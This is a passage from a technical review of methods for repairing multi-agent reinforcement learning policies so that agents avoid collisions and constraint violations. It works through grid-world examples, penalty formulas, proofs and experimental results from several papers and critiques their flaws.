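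Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the requirements. The resulting patch changes the controller only in the selected cells. ReachECO may stop without finding a repair, but if it returns a repaired controller, that controller is provably safe for the stated horizon, given a sound model of the environment.

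The patch is in effect an override built into the controller, so its results offer some evidence about the option that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta rejected. In a test where a car follows another at constant speed, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five controllers, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. An override therefore does not have to reduce the reward, at least when a search over later steps selects its actions. Given only which states were collisions, the method took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 percent of the controller's actions. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary neural networks for 200,000 steps, which changed 41.4 percent of the actions and left none of the networks safe in every test.

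In another task, 1,000 simulated runs had shown no unsafe behaviour, but the proof still failed. Changing 39 cells was enough to complete the proof. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, because the verifier overestimates which states the controller can reach. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables and name larger systems as the main challenge. The search also takes a lot of computation when the harmful action comes many steps before the violation.

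## Repairing several agents that share a policy

A single agent avoiding a fixed obstacle only has to find free space, but an agent in a team may swerve into a teammate. If both agents run the same network, correcting one agent's behavior also changes the other's.

An earlier counterexample-guided method for several agents did not account for collisions. Zhao (2022), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, had two agents learn from an expert's demonstrations on an 8 by 8 grid with an unsafe area. A model checker calculated each agent's probability of entering that area, and the runs that entered it became counterexamples for the next round of learning. The probabilities fell from 92 and 87 percent to 34 and 26 percent, still above the 25 percent limit. Zhao assumed that the agents do not interact and checked only local requirements, so no repair could cause a collision. The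 method also scales badly. One check took 21 seconds on this grid but 40 minutes on a 16 by 16 grid, where two agents have 65,536 joint states.

### Steering one agent into another

Gangopadhyay and colleagues use a small grid world to show what changes when agents do interact. Two agents, A1 and A2, can move right, move up or wait. An agent loses 1 point for moving and 2 for waiting. The cell in row 2, column 2 is on fire and carries a 3-point penalty, and reaching the goal at (0, 4) earns 10 points. A run ends when both agents have reached the goal or after ten steps. The local requirement is that each agent stays out of the fire, and the pairwise requirement is that the distance between the agents stays greater than 0.

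In the first counterexample, A1 starts at (1, 0) and A2 at (2, 1). The table compares A2's trained route with two possible corrections.

| Step | A1 | A2 as trained | A2 goes up at once | A2 waits, then goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2), fire | (1, 1), collision | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 2), collision | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 3), collision | (1, 3), collision | (1, 2) |
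| 4 | (0, 3) | (0, 3), collision | (0, 3), collision | (1, 3) |
| 5 | (0, 4), goal | (0, 4), goal | (0, 4), goal | (0, 3) |
| 6 | (0, 4) | – | – | (0, 4), goal |

Gangopadhyay and colleagues classify the trained run as a local violation because A2 enters the fire. Sending A2 up instead would make it collide with A1 at (1, 1), so they have A2 wait one step first and then follow one cell behind A1.

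The trained run already contains collisions that the paper does not mention. The agents meet at (1, 3) in step 3 and stay together until they reach the goal. Going up immediately moves the first collision from step 3 to step 1. A developer who treats this run only as a local counterexample could steer A2 around the fire and still leave the collision at (1, 3). Waiting for one step removes every collision on the way to the goal.

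The pairwise requirement also needs an exception. Both agents have to finish at (0, 4), where their distance is 0, so every successful run violates "distance greater than 0". The developer could remove an agent from the grid when it arrives, or apply the requirement only outside the goal.

The order of moves matters too, because the agents in this model act one after another within each step. If A1 moves first, it has left (1, 1) by the time A2 enters. If A2 moves first, it enters while A1 is still there, and a check after every move would detect a collision. A2 would then have to wait for two steps.

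The solution also depends on what A2 can observe. A2 has to wait at (2, 1) and then go up from there, but the policies have no memory. If A2 observed only its own position, a deterministic policy that waited there once would wait there until the run ended. A2's observation must therefore include something that changes while it waits, such as A1's position.

### How a correction spreads through a shared network

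With parameter sharing, A1 uses the same network that learns to wait at (2, 1). If A1 starts at (2, 1) in another run, it may wait there too, even when nobody is in the way. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that forcing a correction on one agent may therefore disrupt the others.

Experiments show that this kind of interference occurs in ordinary training. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions, and compared the agents' *gradients*, the directions in which each agent's data would push the weights. When a shared network received both an agent identifier and the observation, the gradients tended to point in opposing directions, so one agent's improvement undid another's. When the network received only the identifier, the gradients were almost independent. Withholding the observation is not a general remedy, because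 most tasks require the agents to observe their surroundings.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that *low variance* updates, whose size and direction depend less on chance, limit the effect of one agent's bad update on a team with shared parameters. The competing algorithm HAPPO, which updates agents one after another, had the most variable results in this setting, and in one environment some of its runs did not converge. Repair is more prone to high-variance updates than ordinary training because its data come from a few failed runs.

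### Penalising every violation

To stop a local repair from causing a collision, Gangopadhyay and colleagues train the sub-policy with a penalty for violating any of the three kinds of specification. At step t, the reward becomes

R + β(φ − t), with φ = φ_local + φ_pairwise + φ_team,

where β sets the importance of safety. They add the penalty only when a requirement fails, and they state that φ is then negative. But φ is a sum, so a comfortable margin on one requirement can cancel a violation of another. A car with a local margin of 1.5 and a pairwise margin of −0.2 has a sum of 1.3, if no team-wide requirement applies. At t = 0, the supposed penalty is a bonus of 1.3β for a collision, and at t = 1 it is still a bonus of 0.3β.

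The same thing happens in the grid world. The local margin there is the reward for the step plus 2, which gives −1 in the fire. The pairwise margin is the distance in moves minus 1, which gives −1 in a shared cell and 0 in neighbouring cells. Without the subtraction, a shared cell would have a margin of 0, and a test for values below 0 would miss the collision. After A1 moves to (1, 1), A2's three possible first actions compare as follows.

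| A2's first action | Local margin | Pairwise margin | Sum of both | Sum of violated margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the fire | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Up, into A1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0, the published formula penalises neither unsafe action. Counting only the violated margins separates them from waiting. A corrected penalty is

β × Σ min(0, φₖ / cₖ),

where k runs over all the requirements and cₖ is a scale for each one.

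In the pseudocode, the condition for applying the penalty joins the three margins with "or". Under the paper's rules, "or" means the maximum, which is negative only if all three requirements fail. According to the text, however, one failure is enough, so a program should test whether the minimum is negative.

If a developer penalises only the lowest margin instead of a sum, then in a run that violates two requirements, improving the less serious violation does not reduce the penalty. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) describes the same trade-off in searches for counterexamples. A sum of margins reflects a fall in any of them, whereas the minimum reflects only the worst. The paper's method records separately whether the requirement holds, so a large positive margin cannot hide a failure. Adding only the violated margins has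 a similar effect in training.

The scales are necessary because the margins have different units, as the drone's battery and height do. Suppose a package tilts 0.05 radians too far while two walkers overlap by 0.5 metres. The tilt makes up 9 percent of the total violation when measured in radians, but 85 percent when measured in degrees, because 0.05 radians is 2.9 degrees. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem and note that replacing minimum and maximum with sums and products does not solve it. For the walkers, the developer could set c to 0.05 radians for the tilt and 0.5 metres for the overlap, which treats these two violations as equally serious.

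If the policy cannot avoid a collision, subtracting t also makes training favour an early, severe one over a late, slight one. A car that overlaps another by 2 metres at step 5 receives a penalty of 7β, while one that overlaps by 0.2 metres at step 50 receives 50.2β. β may vary from step to step, so a developer could offset this, but leaving out t is simpler.

Even the corrected penalty works only if β is large enough. In the paper's example calculation, the rewards for the fire and the goal replace the ordinary negative reward for a move, so A2 earns 4 points on its trained route, 6 if it goes up at once and 4 if it waits first. A policy trained only on reward should therefore prefer going up at once and colliding with A1. That route has four collisions before the goal, each with a margin of −1, so with the penalty it earns 6 − 4β. Waiting first is better for A2 only if β is above 0.5.

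### Correcting the shared network

All counterexamples first go through the procedure for *Type-1* runs, those in which the agents still have a safe route to the goal:

1. Create a sub-policy and a critic with random weights.
2. Start the sub-policy from the beginning of each counterexample and let it play until the run ends, adding the penalty whenever a requirement fails.
3. Train the sub-policy and its critic on these runs.
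4. Let the sub-policy choose actions for each counterexample, and compute their advantage with the new critic.
5. If the advantage is positive, update the original policy towards these actions.

The sub-policy starts from random weights because the safe route may be very different from the original one. The last step uses the single-agent method's ratio of the original policy's probability to the sub-policy's, but multiplies it by the advantage:

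λ = A × π_old(a|s) / π_sub(a|s).

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta set the advantage to 1, so every accepted action counted equally. With the new rule, if A2's wait has an advantage of 3 and A1's next move has an advantage of 0.2, the wait counts fifteen times as much at the same probability ratio. The update therefore gives more weight to the actions that matter for the repair.

The update has to use the new critic, which was trained on both reward and penalties. The original critic was trained only on reward, so it would assign a safe detour a lower value than the shorter, unsafe route, and the update would reject the repair.

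A positive advantage means only that the run went better than the critic predicted, so the action may still be unsafe. If the critic predicts −20 because most runs end in a serious collision, a run with a slight collision and a total of −12 has an advantage of 8, and the update would reinforce its actions. The single-agent method used only actions from runs without a violation, and a developer should keep that filter.

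The paper also requires the advantage of "all actions" to be positive. If this applied to each action separately, hardly any long run would pass, because the advantages of the sub-policy's actions average zero once the critic accurately estimates the sub-policy's average result. The pseudocode seems to require only that a single advantage for the whole run be positive, which is easier to satisfy.

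It also matters whether the program clips the ratio or the product λ of the ratio and the advantage. In the earlier braking example, the sub-policy brakes with probability 0.8 and the original policy with probability 0.1. Suppose the advantage is now 5. If the program clips the ratio at 1.2 before multiplying by the advantage, as PPO normally does, the update can still raise the braking probability to 0.96. If it clips λ at 1.2, as the formula might suggest, the update stops at 0.19. Clipping λ would make the corrections with the largest advantages the weakest, which is presumably not the intention.

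Like the single-agent update, this one uses only the counterexamples, so it does not directly preserve the agents' behaviour in runs that were already safe. König and colleagues draw some of their training runs from ordinary starts, and a developer could do the same here.

Methods from ordinary multi-agent training could also help. *GRASP* (2026) looks for a direction that improves every agent by choosing the shortest weighted average of their gradients. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for A1 and (−1, 1) for A2. Their plain average is (1.5, 1), and a small step in that direction would make A2 worse. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), which improves both. *GRASP* adds this common direction to each agent's own gradient, whereas a repair of one shared network could follow the common direction alone. If the gradients point in opposite directions,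 the shortest average is zero and no such step exists.

*HyperMARL* instead changes the network, using a second network to generate separate weights for each agent from its identifier. Tessera and colleagues tested this in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. It performed about as well as six competing methods and let agents behave as differently from one another as agents with separate networks do. Correcting A2 could then change A1 less, but would still change it somewhat because both agents depend on the network that generates the weights.

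A policy can also be repaired without changing its weights. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) argue that retraining takes a lot of resources and may damage skills the policy already has. For a team of quadrotors, they instead adjust the signals inside the trained network while it runs. A model predicts what those signals would be shortly before a collision, which makes the drones react earlier and more cautiously. This removes the risk that a weight update affects behavior in other situations, but the editing, like a shield, has to run whenever the drones fly.

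### Giving up the goal

Some counterexamples, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues call *Type-2*, have no safe route to the goal. In the second grid-world run, A1 starts at (4, 0) and A2 at (5, 0). A1 moves to (4, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 2), and A2 follows one cell behind. A1 enters the fire in step 4 and A2 in step 5, and both then continue to the goal. (The paper labels two of A2's moves "left", but the coordinates show that they go right.) Obstacles block the other routes, so the agents can stay safe only by stopping.

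In the repaired run, both agents move normally for three steps. A1 then waits at (3, 2) and A2 at (4, 2) until time runs out. They could also have waited at their starting cells, but the method is meant to find the safe run closest to the original.

A2 has to stop earlier than the fire alone would require. In the original run, its last cell before the fire was (3, 2). A1 now occupies that cell, so A2 would collide with it by moving there. The saddle state must therefore be the last joint state before any agent's violation, here A1 at (3, 2) and A2 at (4, 2). A separate saddle state for each agent would put both agents in the same cell.

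The Type-2 procedure trains a copy of the policy that came out of the first repair:

1. Start each remaining counterexample at its saddle state.
2. Give the ordinary reward while the safety margin is comfortably positive.
3. Give a fixed positive reward δ when the margin is close to zero but the requirement still holds.
4. Give only the penalty when the margin is negative.
5. Train the copy directly on these runs.

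This stage needs no sub-policy because the agents do not have to discover a new route, and because training starts from the existing policy and uses clipped updates to keep the changes small.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues use A1's choice at (3, 2) to explain why this stage needs a critic trained for safety. Under the ordinary reward, they value going up into the fire at 7 and waiting at −10, but both sums contain mistakes. They calculate the value of going up as −3 + 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 10. Nothing in the game explains the +3, and without it the value is 4. For waiting, six steps at −2 each give −12, not −10. A1 arrives after three of its ten steps, so it would wait for seven, which gives −14. The conclusion still holds, because the original critic gives waiting a much lower value than entering the fire.

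With the new rewards, six steps of waiting are worth 6δ. The advantage is this value minus the critic's estimate, so the paper's conclusion that the advantage is positive holds while the critic still predicts that A1 will enter the fire. Once the policy reliably waits and the critic's estimate reaches 6δ, the advantage is zero and the updates stop reinforcing waiting, as they should.

Rewarding margins close to zero could be unsafe outside the grid. A car that receives δ whenever the gap ahead is close to zero may learn to drive as close as possible, where a slight disturbance would cause a collision. The developer could require a larger minimum gap, or give δ for every safe state in which the car has stopped. For a car, training also has to start before the saddle state, as in the single-agent case.

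The method treats every run that the first stage fails to correct as Type-2, without first testing whether the run has a safe route to the goal. If a safe route exists but the sub-policy did not train long enough to find it, the agents learn to stop even though they could have reached the goal. Before accepting such a repair, a developer could search for a safe route with a planner or train the sub-policy again from different random weights.

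*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) instead estimates how safe and how recoverable a state is, and uses these estimates to decide when to change the original policy's action. On 1,708 scenarios from the driving benchmark nuPlan, the edited policy intervened more where the original was unsafe than where it was safe. It also repaired more of the unsafe scenarios than a policy trained specifically for safety, which repaired 45.5 percent. These results support changing the policy's actions selectively, although the estimates can be wrong.

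That leaves the *irrecoverable* starts, such as an agent that starts in the fire. No policy can undo the violation, but it may still be able to limit the harm. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use a training penalty that works in such states. They calculate B, the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill from now on, and then compute

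μ = B(s′) − (1 − κ) max(B(s), 0),

where κ sets how much of the margin the vehicles may use up in one step. A negative μ leads to a penalty. With κ = 0.5, a drop in B from 2 to 0.5 gives μ = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the vehicles receive a penalty before they are in danger of colliding. If B is already −1, the second term is zero and μ equals the next value of B. An action that raises B to −0.8 then receives a smaller penalty than one that leaves it at −1. This penalty also covers the earlier case of a car that starts with a positive gap but is too fast to stop.

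### Choosing which agent yields

In the first grid-world run, A1 could wait instead of A2 and then follow A2 up. When A2 waits, A1 earns 6 points and A2 earns 4. When A1 waits, the scores are reversed, so the team earns 10 either way. If both wait, each loses 2 points and they face the same choice again. Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor either agent as the one that waits, as long as exactly one does.

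The smallest change would be to alter only A2's behaviour, since the fire already forces it to change its route. If A1 waits, both agents have to change. But the sub-policy starts from random weights and its reward doesn't encourage staying close to the original run, so it may learn either solution. Different counterexamples could also lead to different solutions in similar situations, which would give the shared network contradictory corrections.

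Every agent also receives the penalty for every violation in the run, whichever agents caused it. If the last of three cars hits the middle one, the front car receives the same penalty, although it may have had no influence on the collision. Training averages over many runs, which can reveal whose actions matter, but a repair has only a few counterexamples to learn from. A developer could instead divide the penalty among the cars according to each one's part in the collision.

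The choice is hardest for agents with identical observations, like the two cars that reach a crossing from mirror-image positions. Choosing at random helps only partly. If each car waits with probability p, independently of the other, the probability that exactly one waits is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Tessera and colleagues prove that, in their two-agent game, a shared policy without identifiers cannot reach the best outcome, in which the agents reliably choose different actions. In a longer version of the game, two separate networks earned 0.88 on average, a shared network with identifiers 0.64, and one without them 0.50. In a game that rewarded identical actions, the shared network without identifiers earned the full 1.00 and separate networks 0.83. A repair that requires one agent to yield is therefore difficult when the agents share parameters.

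A fixed rule can determine before training how much each agent yields. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred action. Each agent has a weight for such departures, and the method minimises the weighted sum of squared departures while keeping the agents apart. Suppose two cars with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 must reduce their closing speed by 3 metres per second. The first car gives up 2.25 metres per second and the second 0.75, so the car with the lower weight yields more.

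Equal weights are the obvious default, and the collision-avoidance method ORCA originally used them. They work well if both agents can swerve a little, but they do not determine which agent goes first. In *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (2022), two agents with equal weights moved symmetrically while exchanging places. In another trial, one agent had more freedom than the other, but the two still nearly blocked each other, and a right-hand rule resolved the conflict.

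Developers can also learn the rule from human drivers. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that its learned model assigns more responsibility to the car behind, and makes a car that has stopped at an intersection responsible for not interfering with one already crossing. But human data do not always contain a clear rule. When two drivers who wanted to swap lanes started side by side at the same speed, either might go first. Remy and colleagues found that their model then assigned equal responsibility everywhere, which again leaves open who should yield.

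For moving vehicles, Xu and colleagues calculate the shares from the positions. They predict the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a standstill, and divide the part of it that the cars may safely use up. Car i receives the share

ρᵢ = (fᵢ + ℓ) / (fᵢ + fⱼ + 2ℓ),

where fᵢ is how far the other car lies ahead of car i, or zero if it is not ahead, and ℓ is a constant. If the front car is 8 metres ahead and ℓ is 1 metre, the rear car receives 9/10 and the front car 1/10. An equal split would reserve half of the room for the front car, which is moving away and cannot use it, and the rear car would have to brake more than necessary. Any two shares that add up to 1 keep the cars apart under the method's assumptions, so the choice affects how freely they can drive but not whether they are safe.

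A repair could use such a rule to decide which agent's action to correct in each counterexample. Both agents must then reach the same answer from their own observations. Suppose the car further from a crossing has to yield, and the cars are 10.0 and 10.2 metres away. If each car underestimates its own distance by 0.3 metres but measures the other's correctly, each calculates that it is closer, so neither yields.

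## What the multi-agent method guarantees and what the experiments show

Gangopadhyay and colleagues support their repair method with a mathematical claim and with experiments on three tasks. The claim is that every update makes the policy safer if β, the weight of the safety penalty, is large enough. For a violation at step h, the weight must satisfy

β_h > r_h / −(φ − h),

where r_h is the reward for the step and φ is the sum of the safety margins in the state it leads to.

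This is equivalent to r_h + β_h(φ − h) < 0, so the penalty has to exceed the reward for the step that causes the violation. Suppose step 3 earns 7 points and leads to a state with φ = −0.5. The bound is then 7 / 3.5 = 2. At β = 2 the reward and the penalty cancel out, and at β = 3 the agent loses 3.5 points.

At step 0, the same violation requires a weight above 14. A violation of −0.01 requires more than 700, and one of −0.001 more than 7,000. No fixed weight covers every violation at step 0, because φ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The step number prevents this from step 1 onwards, where a weight of r_h / h is always enough. Type-2 training starts at the saddle state, one step before the violation, so if a program counts steps from there, the first violation would often occur at step 0.

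Leaving the step number out of the penalty would spread the problem to every step. A developer could instead subtract a constant, such as 1. The penalised reward is then r + β(φ − 1), which is negative for every violation if β equals the largest reward for a single step.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof uses a standard identity that expresses the difference in performance between two policies in terms of advantages. At the saddle state of a counterexample, the identity reduces to the reward of the new run minus the penalised reward of the old run, both averaged over the runs that could follow. Gangopadhyay and colleagues then drop the average and take the new run's reward to be positive, because that run either reaches the goal or collects the reward δ for staying safe. They also require the penalised reward to be negative at each violating step of the old run.

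The proposition's argument that the updates lead to safe runs assumes that the new run is already safe. Even a safe run can have a negative reward. In the grid world, A2 earns 6 points minus 2 for each wait, so a safe route with four waits earns −2.

A more serious gap is that the bound covers only the steps that end in a violation, though a safe step in the old run may earn the reward for reaching the goal. When A2 goes up at once, it collides with A1 four times and then reaches the goal. Each collision step has a reward of −1, so any positive β satisfies the bound. If β is 0.1 and only the violated margins count, the penalties are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which total 1. A2 then earns 6 − 1 = 5 points by colliding and only 4 by waiting first, so switching to the safe route lowers the performance measure even though β satisfies the bound.

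A sound condition on β would compare total rewards over whole runs. Without penalties, the colliding route earns 2 points more than the safe one. Its penalties add up to 10β, so the safe route scores higher only if β exceeds 0.2. Even then, training is not guaranteed to find the safe route.

Dropping the average is also a problem. The paper justifies this step by saying that the average is taken over the length of the run, but it is taken over the different runs that a random policy can produce. A policy that earns 4 points in nine runs out of ten and −100 in the tenth averages −6.4, even though most of its runs look fine. The proposition also does not cover runs that were safe before the repair, because the saddle states come only from the counterexamples that the search found.

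The measure that is supposed to improve also combines reward with safety. With β = 3, a violation that deepens from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers the measure by another 0.3. If the reward rises by 1 at the same time, the measure improves even though the agents become less safe.

A second proposition is that a Type-2 repair cannot increase the reward of a run if the original policy was optimal. Consistent with this, the sub-policies in the experiments never earned more reward than the original policies. But trained networks are often not optimal, and Kresse and colleagues increased the reward of a car-following controller by repairing it.

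### The extra condition for several agents

The proof deals with one agent. For M agents, Gangopadhyay and colleagues add the condition that each agent's probability ratio stays within

[1 − α/M, 1 + α/M],

where α limits how much the policies of the whole team may change in one update. With α = 0.2 and three agents, the range is 0.933 to 1.067. A car that brakes with probability 0.40 in some state may then brake with a probability between 0.373 and 0.427 after the update. In a team of ten, the limits would be 0.392 and 0.408.

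The condition comes from *Monotonic Improvement Guarantees under Non-stationarity for Decentralized PPO* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022). The theory behind PPO assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way before and after an update, which is false when the teammates are learning too. Sun and colleagues therefore limit the sum of all the agents' policy changes. They measure each change by its *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If the braking probability rises from 0.40 to 0.427 and the only other action is accelerating, the distance is 0.027.

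According to their theorem, an update improves an agent's expected discounted reward by at least

[G − 2γA_max α / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Here G is the estimated gain from all the agents' changes, A_max is the largest possible advantage, and α is the sum of the distances. For the usual discount factors, the formula does not support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that improvement follows when α is small enough. Moving probability from the worst action to the best gains at most 2A_max per unit, so G cannot exceed 2A_max α. With γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted is 99 times this bound. Reducing α shrinks the bound and the subtracted amount in proportion, so the theorem never guarantees an improvement for any γ of 0.5 or more. The single-agent theorem subtracts a term proportional to α², so small updates do help there.

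*Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) disputes the guarantee for another reason. It argues that independent PPO may not improve the policy at every update, because how often an agent visits each state may change as its teammates learn. This objection concerns agents that train without central coordination, but the repair method trains all agents together.

Sun and colleagues' experiments support using small updates better than their theorem does. In StarCraft battles, teams trained with a clipping value of 0.1 improved steadily and did better than teams with larger values on all four maps. With values of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on maps with many agents. However, clipping does not enforce the condition. Some ratios exceeded 1.2 with a value of 0.1, and some reached 1.6 with a value of 0.3, so a developer who sets the value to 0.067 for three agents still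 has to measure the ratios.

The Type-1 repair has a further problem because it uses a different ratio. Sun and colleagues divide an agent's new probability of an action by its old probability, while the repair divides it by the sub-policy's. In the earlier braking example, the sub-policy brakes with probability 0.8 and the original policy with probability 0.1, so the repair's ratio starts at 0.125, outside the permitted range. When the agent's braking probability reaches 0.75, the ratio is 0.94, which is within the range, but by then this one agent's policy has changed by 0.65 in total variation distance, more than three times what α = 0.2 allows for the whole team.

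A developer could meet the real condition by repairing in small steps and comparing each agent's probabilities with those before the step. With α = 0.2 and three agents, moving the braking probability from 0.1 to 0.8 would take at least 39 updates, and ten updates within the range could not double the probability of an action. Gangopadhyay and colleagues needed 10 updates for three cars, 25 for two walking robots and 40 for a robotic ant. The paper reports neither α nor the measured ratios, so the experiments do not show that the condition held.

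Type-2 training does use the ordinary ratio, because it trains a copy of the policy with clipped updates. The condition could apply there if the ratios stayed within the range.

### Counterexamples before and after the repair

The first two tasks are the two walkers with their package and the column of three cars. In the third, the robotic ant walks between walls, and its legs are separate agents. The legs must not hit the walls and the body must stay balanced, but there is no pairwise requirement.

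| Task | Requirement | Counterexamples found | Left after Type-1 repair | Left after Type-2 repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | Local | 133 | 6 | 0 |
| Walkers | Pairwise | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Walkers | Team-wide | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | Local | 25 | 0 | – |
| Cars | Pairwise | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Cars | Team-wide | 21 | 0 | – |
| Ant | Local | 115 | 10 | 0 |
| Ant | Team-wide | 70 | 22 | 10 |

The Type-1 repair corrected 392 of the 437 counterexamples, and the Type-2 repair corrected another 35. The remaining ten come from the ant and start in irrecoverable states, so no policy could have corrected them. If these figures are taken at face value, the method repaired every repairable counterexample.

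The 35 later corrections are less useful than the others because the agents in those runs stay safe by giving up the goal. The paper shows two repaired walkers that stand and balance the package instead of carrying it further.

If the cars give up their goal by stopping at a safe distance from one another, they avoid collisions but violate the team-wide requirement to keep moving. The Type-2 repair corrected five pairwise counterexamples in this task. The dashes in the table mean that the paper gives no local or team-wide counts after that repair, so it is unclear whether the cars kept moving.

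The walkers' results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. The search varies the starting hull angle from 0 to 2π. If a walker must not lean by more than 0.2 radians, over 90 percent of these angles violate the requirement before the walker has moved, and no repair could correct those runs. Yet the table lists all 133 local counterexamples as corrected. The search may have used a narrower range than the paper states, or the program may have applied the requirement as printed and counted upright walkers as failures.

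### Are pairwise violations harder to repair?

The Type-1 repair left 6 of the 62 pairwise counterexamples (9.7 percent) and 16 of the 273 local ones (5.9 percent). Ten of those 16 came from the ant task, which has no pairwise requirement. In the two tasks with both pairwise and local requirements, 6 of the 158 local counterexamples remained (3.8 percent), so the gap between the pairwise and local rates is wider there.

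This would fit the idea that a correction is harder to find when it has to suit two agents, but the evidence is weak. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, and they are not independent, because nearby starts often fail in the same way. Five of the six remaining pairwise counterexamples also come from the cars, so the result depends largely on one task.

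The figures also do not show how repair would work in larger teams, since two walkers form one pair and three cars form only three. The team-wide group had the largest share of remaining counterexamples, at 23 of 102. Ten of those were the ant's irrecoverable starts. Without them, the share is 13 of 92, or 14 percent.

The counts also depend on how the developer searches. Gross and colleagues defined a failure so that about 5 percent of random runs failed. With a genetic search, 27.2 percent of runs failed for a team of four agents that shared a network, but only 5.2 percent for a team of six on the same kind of task. Another search method could therefore have given Gangopadhyay and colleagues a different mix of easy and difficult counterexamples. Gross and colleagues repeated each test 25 times and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. The repair experiments have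 only one count per requirement, so they do not show how much the results would vary between repetitions.

### Baselines

Gangopadhyay and colleagues compared their method with two others:

- *Policy A* is a MAPPO policy that they trained from scratch on the counterexamples, with a penalty for violations but without the weight β.
- *Policy B* is close to the single-agent repair method. It penalises only the requirement that the run violated, sets the advantage to 1, and has no Type-2 repair.

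The full method corrected the largest share of counterexamples in all three tasks. Policy A corrected the smallest share and took the longest to train, while Policy B took about as long as the full method.

Policy A is a weak baseline because it lacks β. In the single-agent experiments, training from scratch on both ordinary runs and counterexamples removed every failure in two of four tasks. A version of Policy A with a well-chosen β might do much better than the one tested.

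Policy B differs from the full method in three ways, so the comparison does not show which changes helped. The table suggests that the Type-2 repair provides part of the benefit, since 45 counterexamples would have remained without it. It offers no similar evidence for the other two changes, which are meant to stop a repair from disturbing other requirements and other agents. Testing those two would require adding them to Policy B one at a time.

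The comparison also leaves out methods that limit violations during training, such as multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, whose developers created the environment that the ant task comes from. Gangopadhyay and colleagues write that such methods often earn poor rewards, but they do not test this on their three tasks.

### Looking for new failures

The table shows how many old counterexamples remain, but a repair can also create new failures. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore searched again with 200 runs of Bayesian optimisation. They present the results for the walkers, where every margin was positive for all three requirements. For the ant, any search that tried one of the ten irrecoverable starts again would find a negative margin.

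Testing for old and new failures separately is good practice. *DreamTest* (2026) describes two ways failure counts for trained agents can be misleading. A training record may list a start as a failure even though the final agent handles it, and a search that begins from known failures may simply find them again. Its remedy is to rerun every case with the final agent and count only new failures.

The retest used the same kind of search as the original test, so it could overlook the same failures. In a lunar lander example from *Gimitest* (2026), an evolutionary search and a fuzzer each found particular clusters of failures, whereas random testing showed that the lander was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. A few hundred random runs after the repair would have been useful.

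### How far the policies moved

The average variation distance between the original and the repaired policy was 2.97 for the walkers (standard deviation 1.33), 7.09 for the cars (0.18) and 5.09 for the ant (1.57). As in the single-agent experiments, the averages cannot be compared across tasks.

The small standard deviation for the cars is more informative. If a repair changed one run in ten by a fixed amount and left the others unchanged, the standard deviation would be three times the average change. For the cars, it is less than 3 percent of the average. If this standard deviation was computed across individual runs, almost every run changed by a similar amount, which would be unexpected from a repair that targets a few failures. If it was computed across repeated measurements of the average, it does not show how the changes were distributed across runs.

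### Later work

Gangopadhyay and colleagues published their code, but no independent team appears to have repeated the three experiments. Among the other repair methods, Boetius and Leue's is untested. The 2026 experiments by König and colleagues and by Kresse and colleagues concern single controllers.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, take a different approach and build safety into the training from the start. Their method estimates from which states the team can stay safe indefinitely. For a state x, the *safety value* under a given joint policy is

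V(x) = min over t of γ_hᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ),

where h(xₜ) is the lowest safety margin t steps later and γ_h is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is at least zero only if no requirement fails at any later step. The earlier car that starts too close to a stationary one to stop in time has a positive margin but a negative safety value.

Each agent has one policy for finding the states that the team can keep safe and another for the task. In those states the agents maximise their reward, and elsewhere they try to keep violations small. Gangopadhyay and colleagues could use a safety value to recognise starts such as the car's, which their check for irrecoverable states misses.

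Li and Azizan prove that their procedure converges when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the environment contains no randomness. The agents update one at a time, so each can account for the changes the others have already made. For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the procedure with neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC, which the convergence proof does not cover. On several benchmarks, MADAC earned more reward and had fewer violations than existing methods.

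The procedure converges to an equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. A pair of agents can get stuck in an unsafe equilibrium. Suppose two walkers carry a package towards a low beam. If both stay upright, the package hits the beam, and the margin is −1. If only one crouches, the package slides off, and the margin is −2. If both crouch, they pass safely with a margin of 1. When both are upright, neither walker can improve the margin by crouching alone, so the procedure may stop there even though a safe joint action exists.

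## When several pairwise requirements cannot all be met

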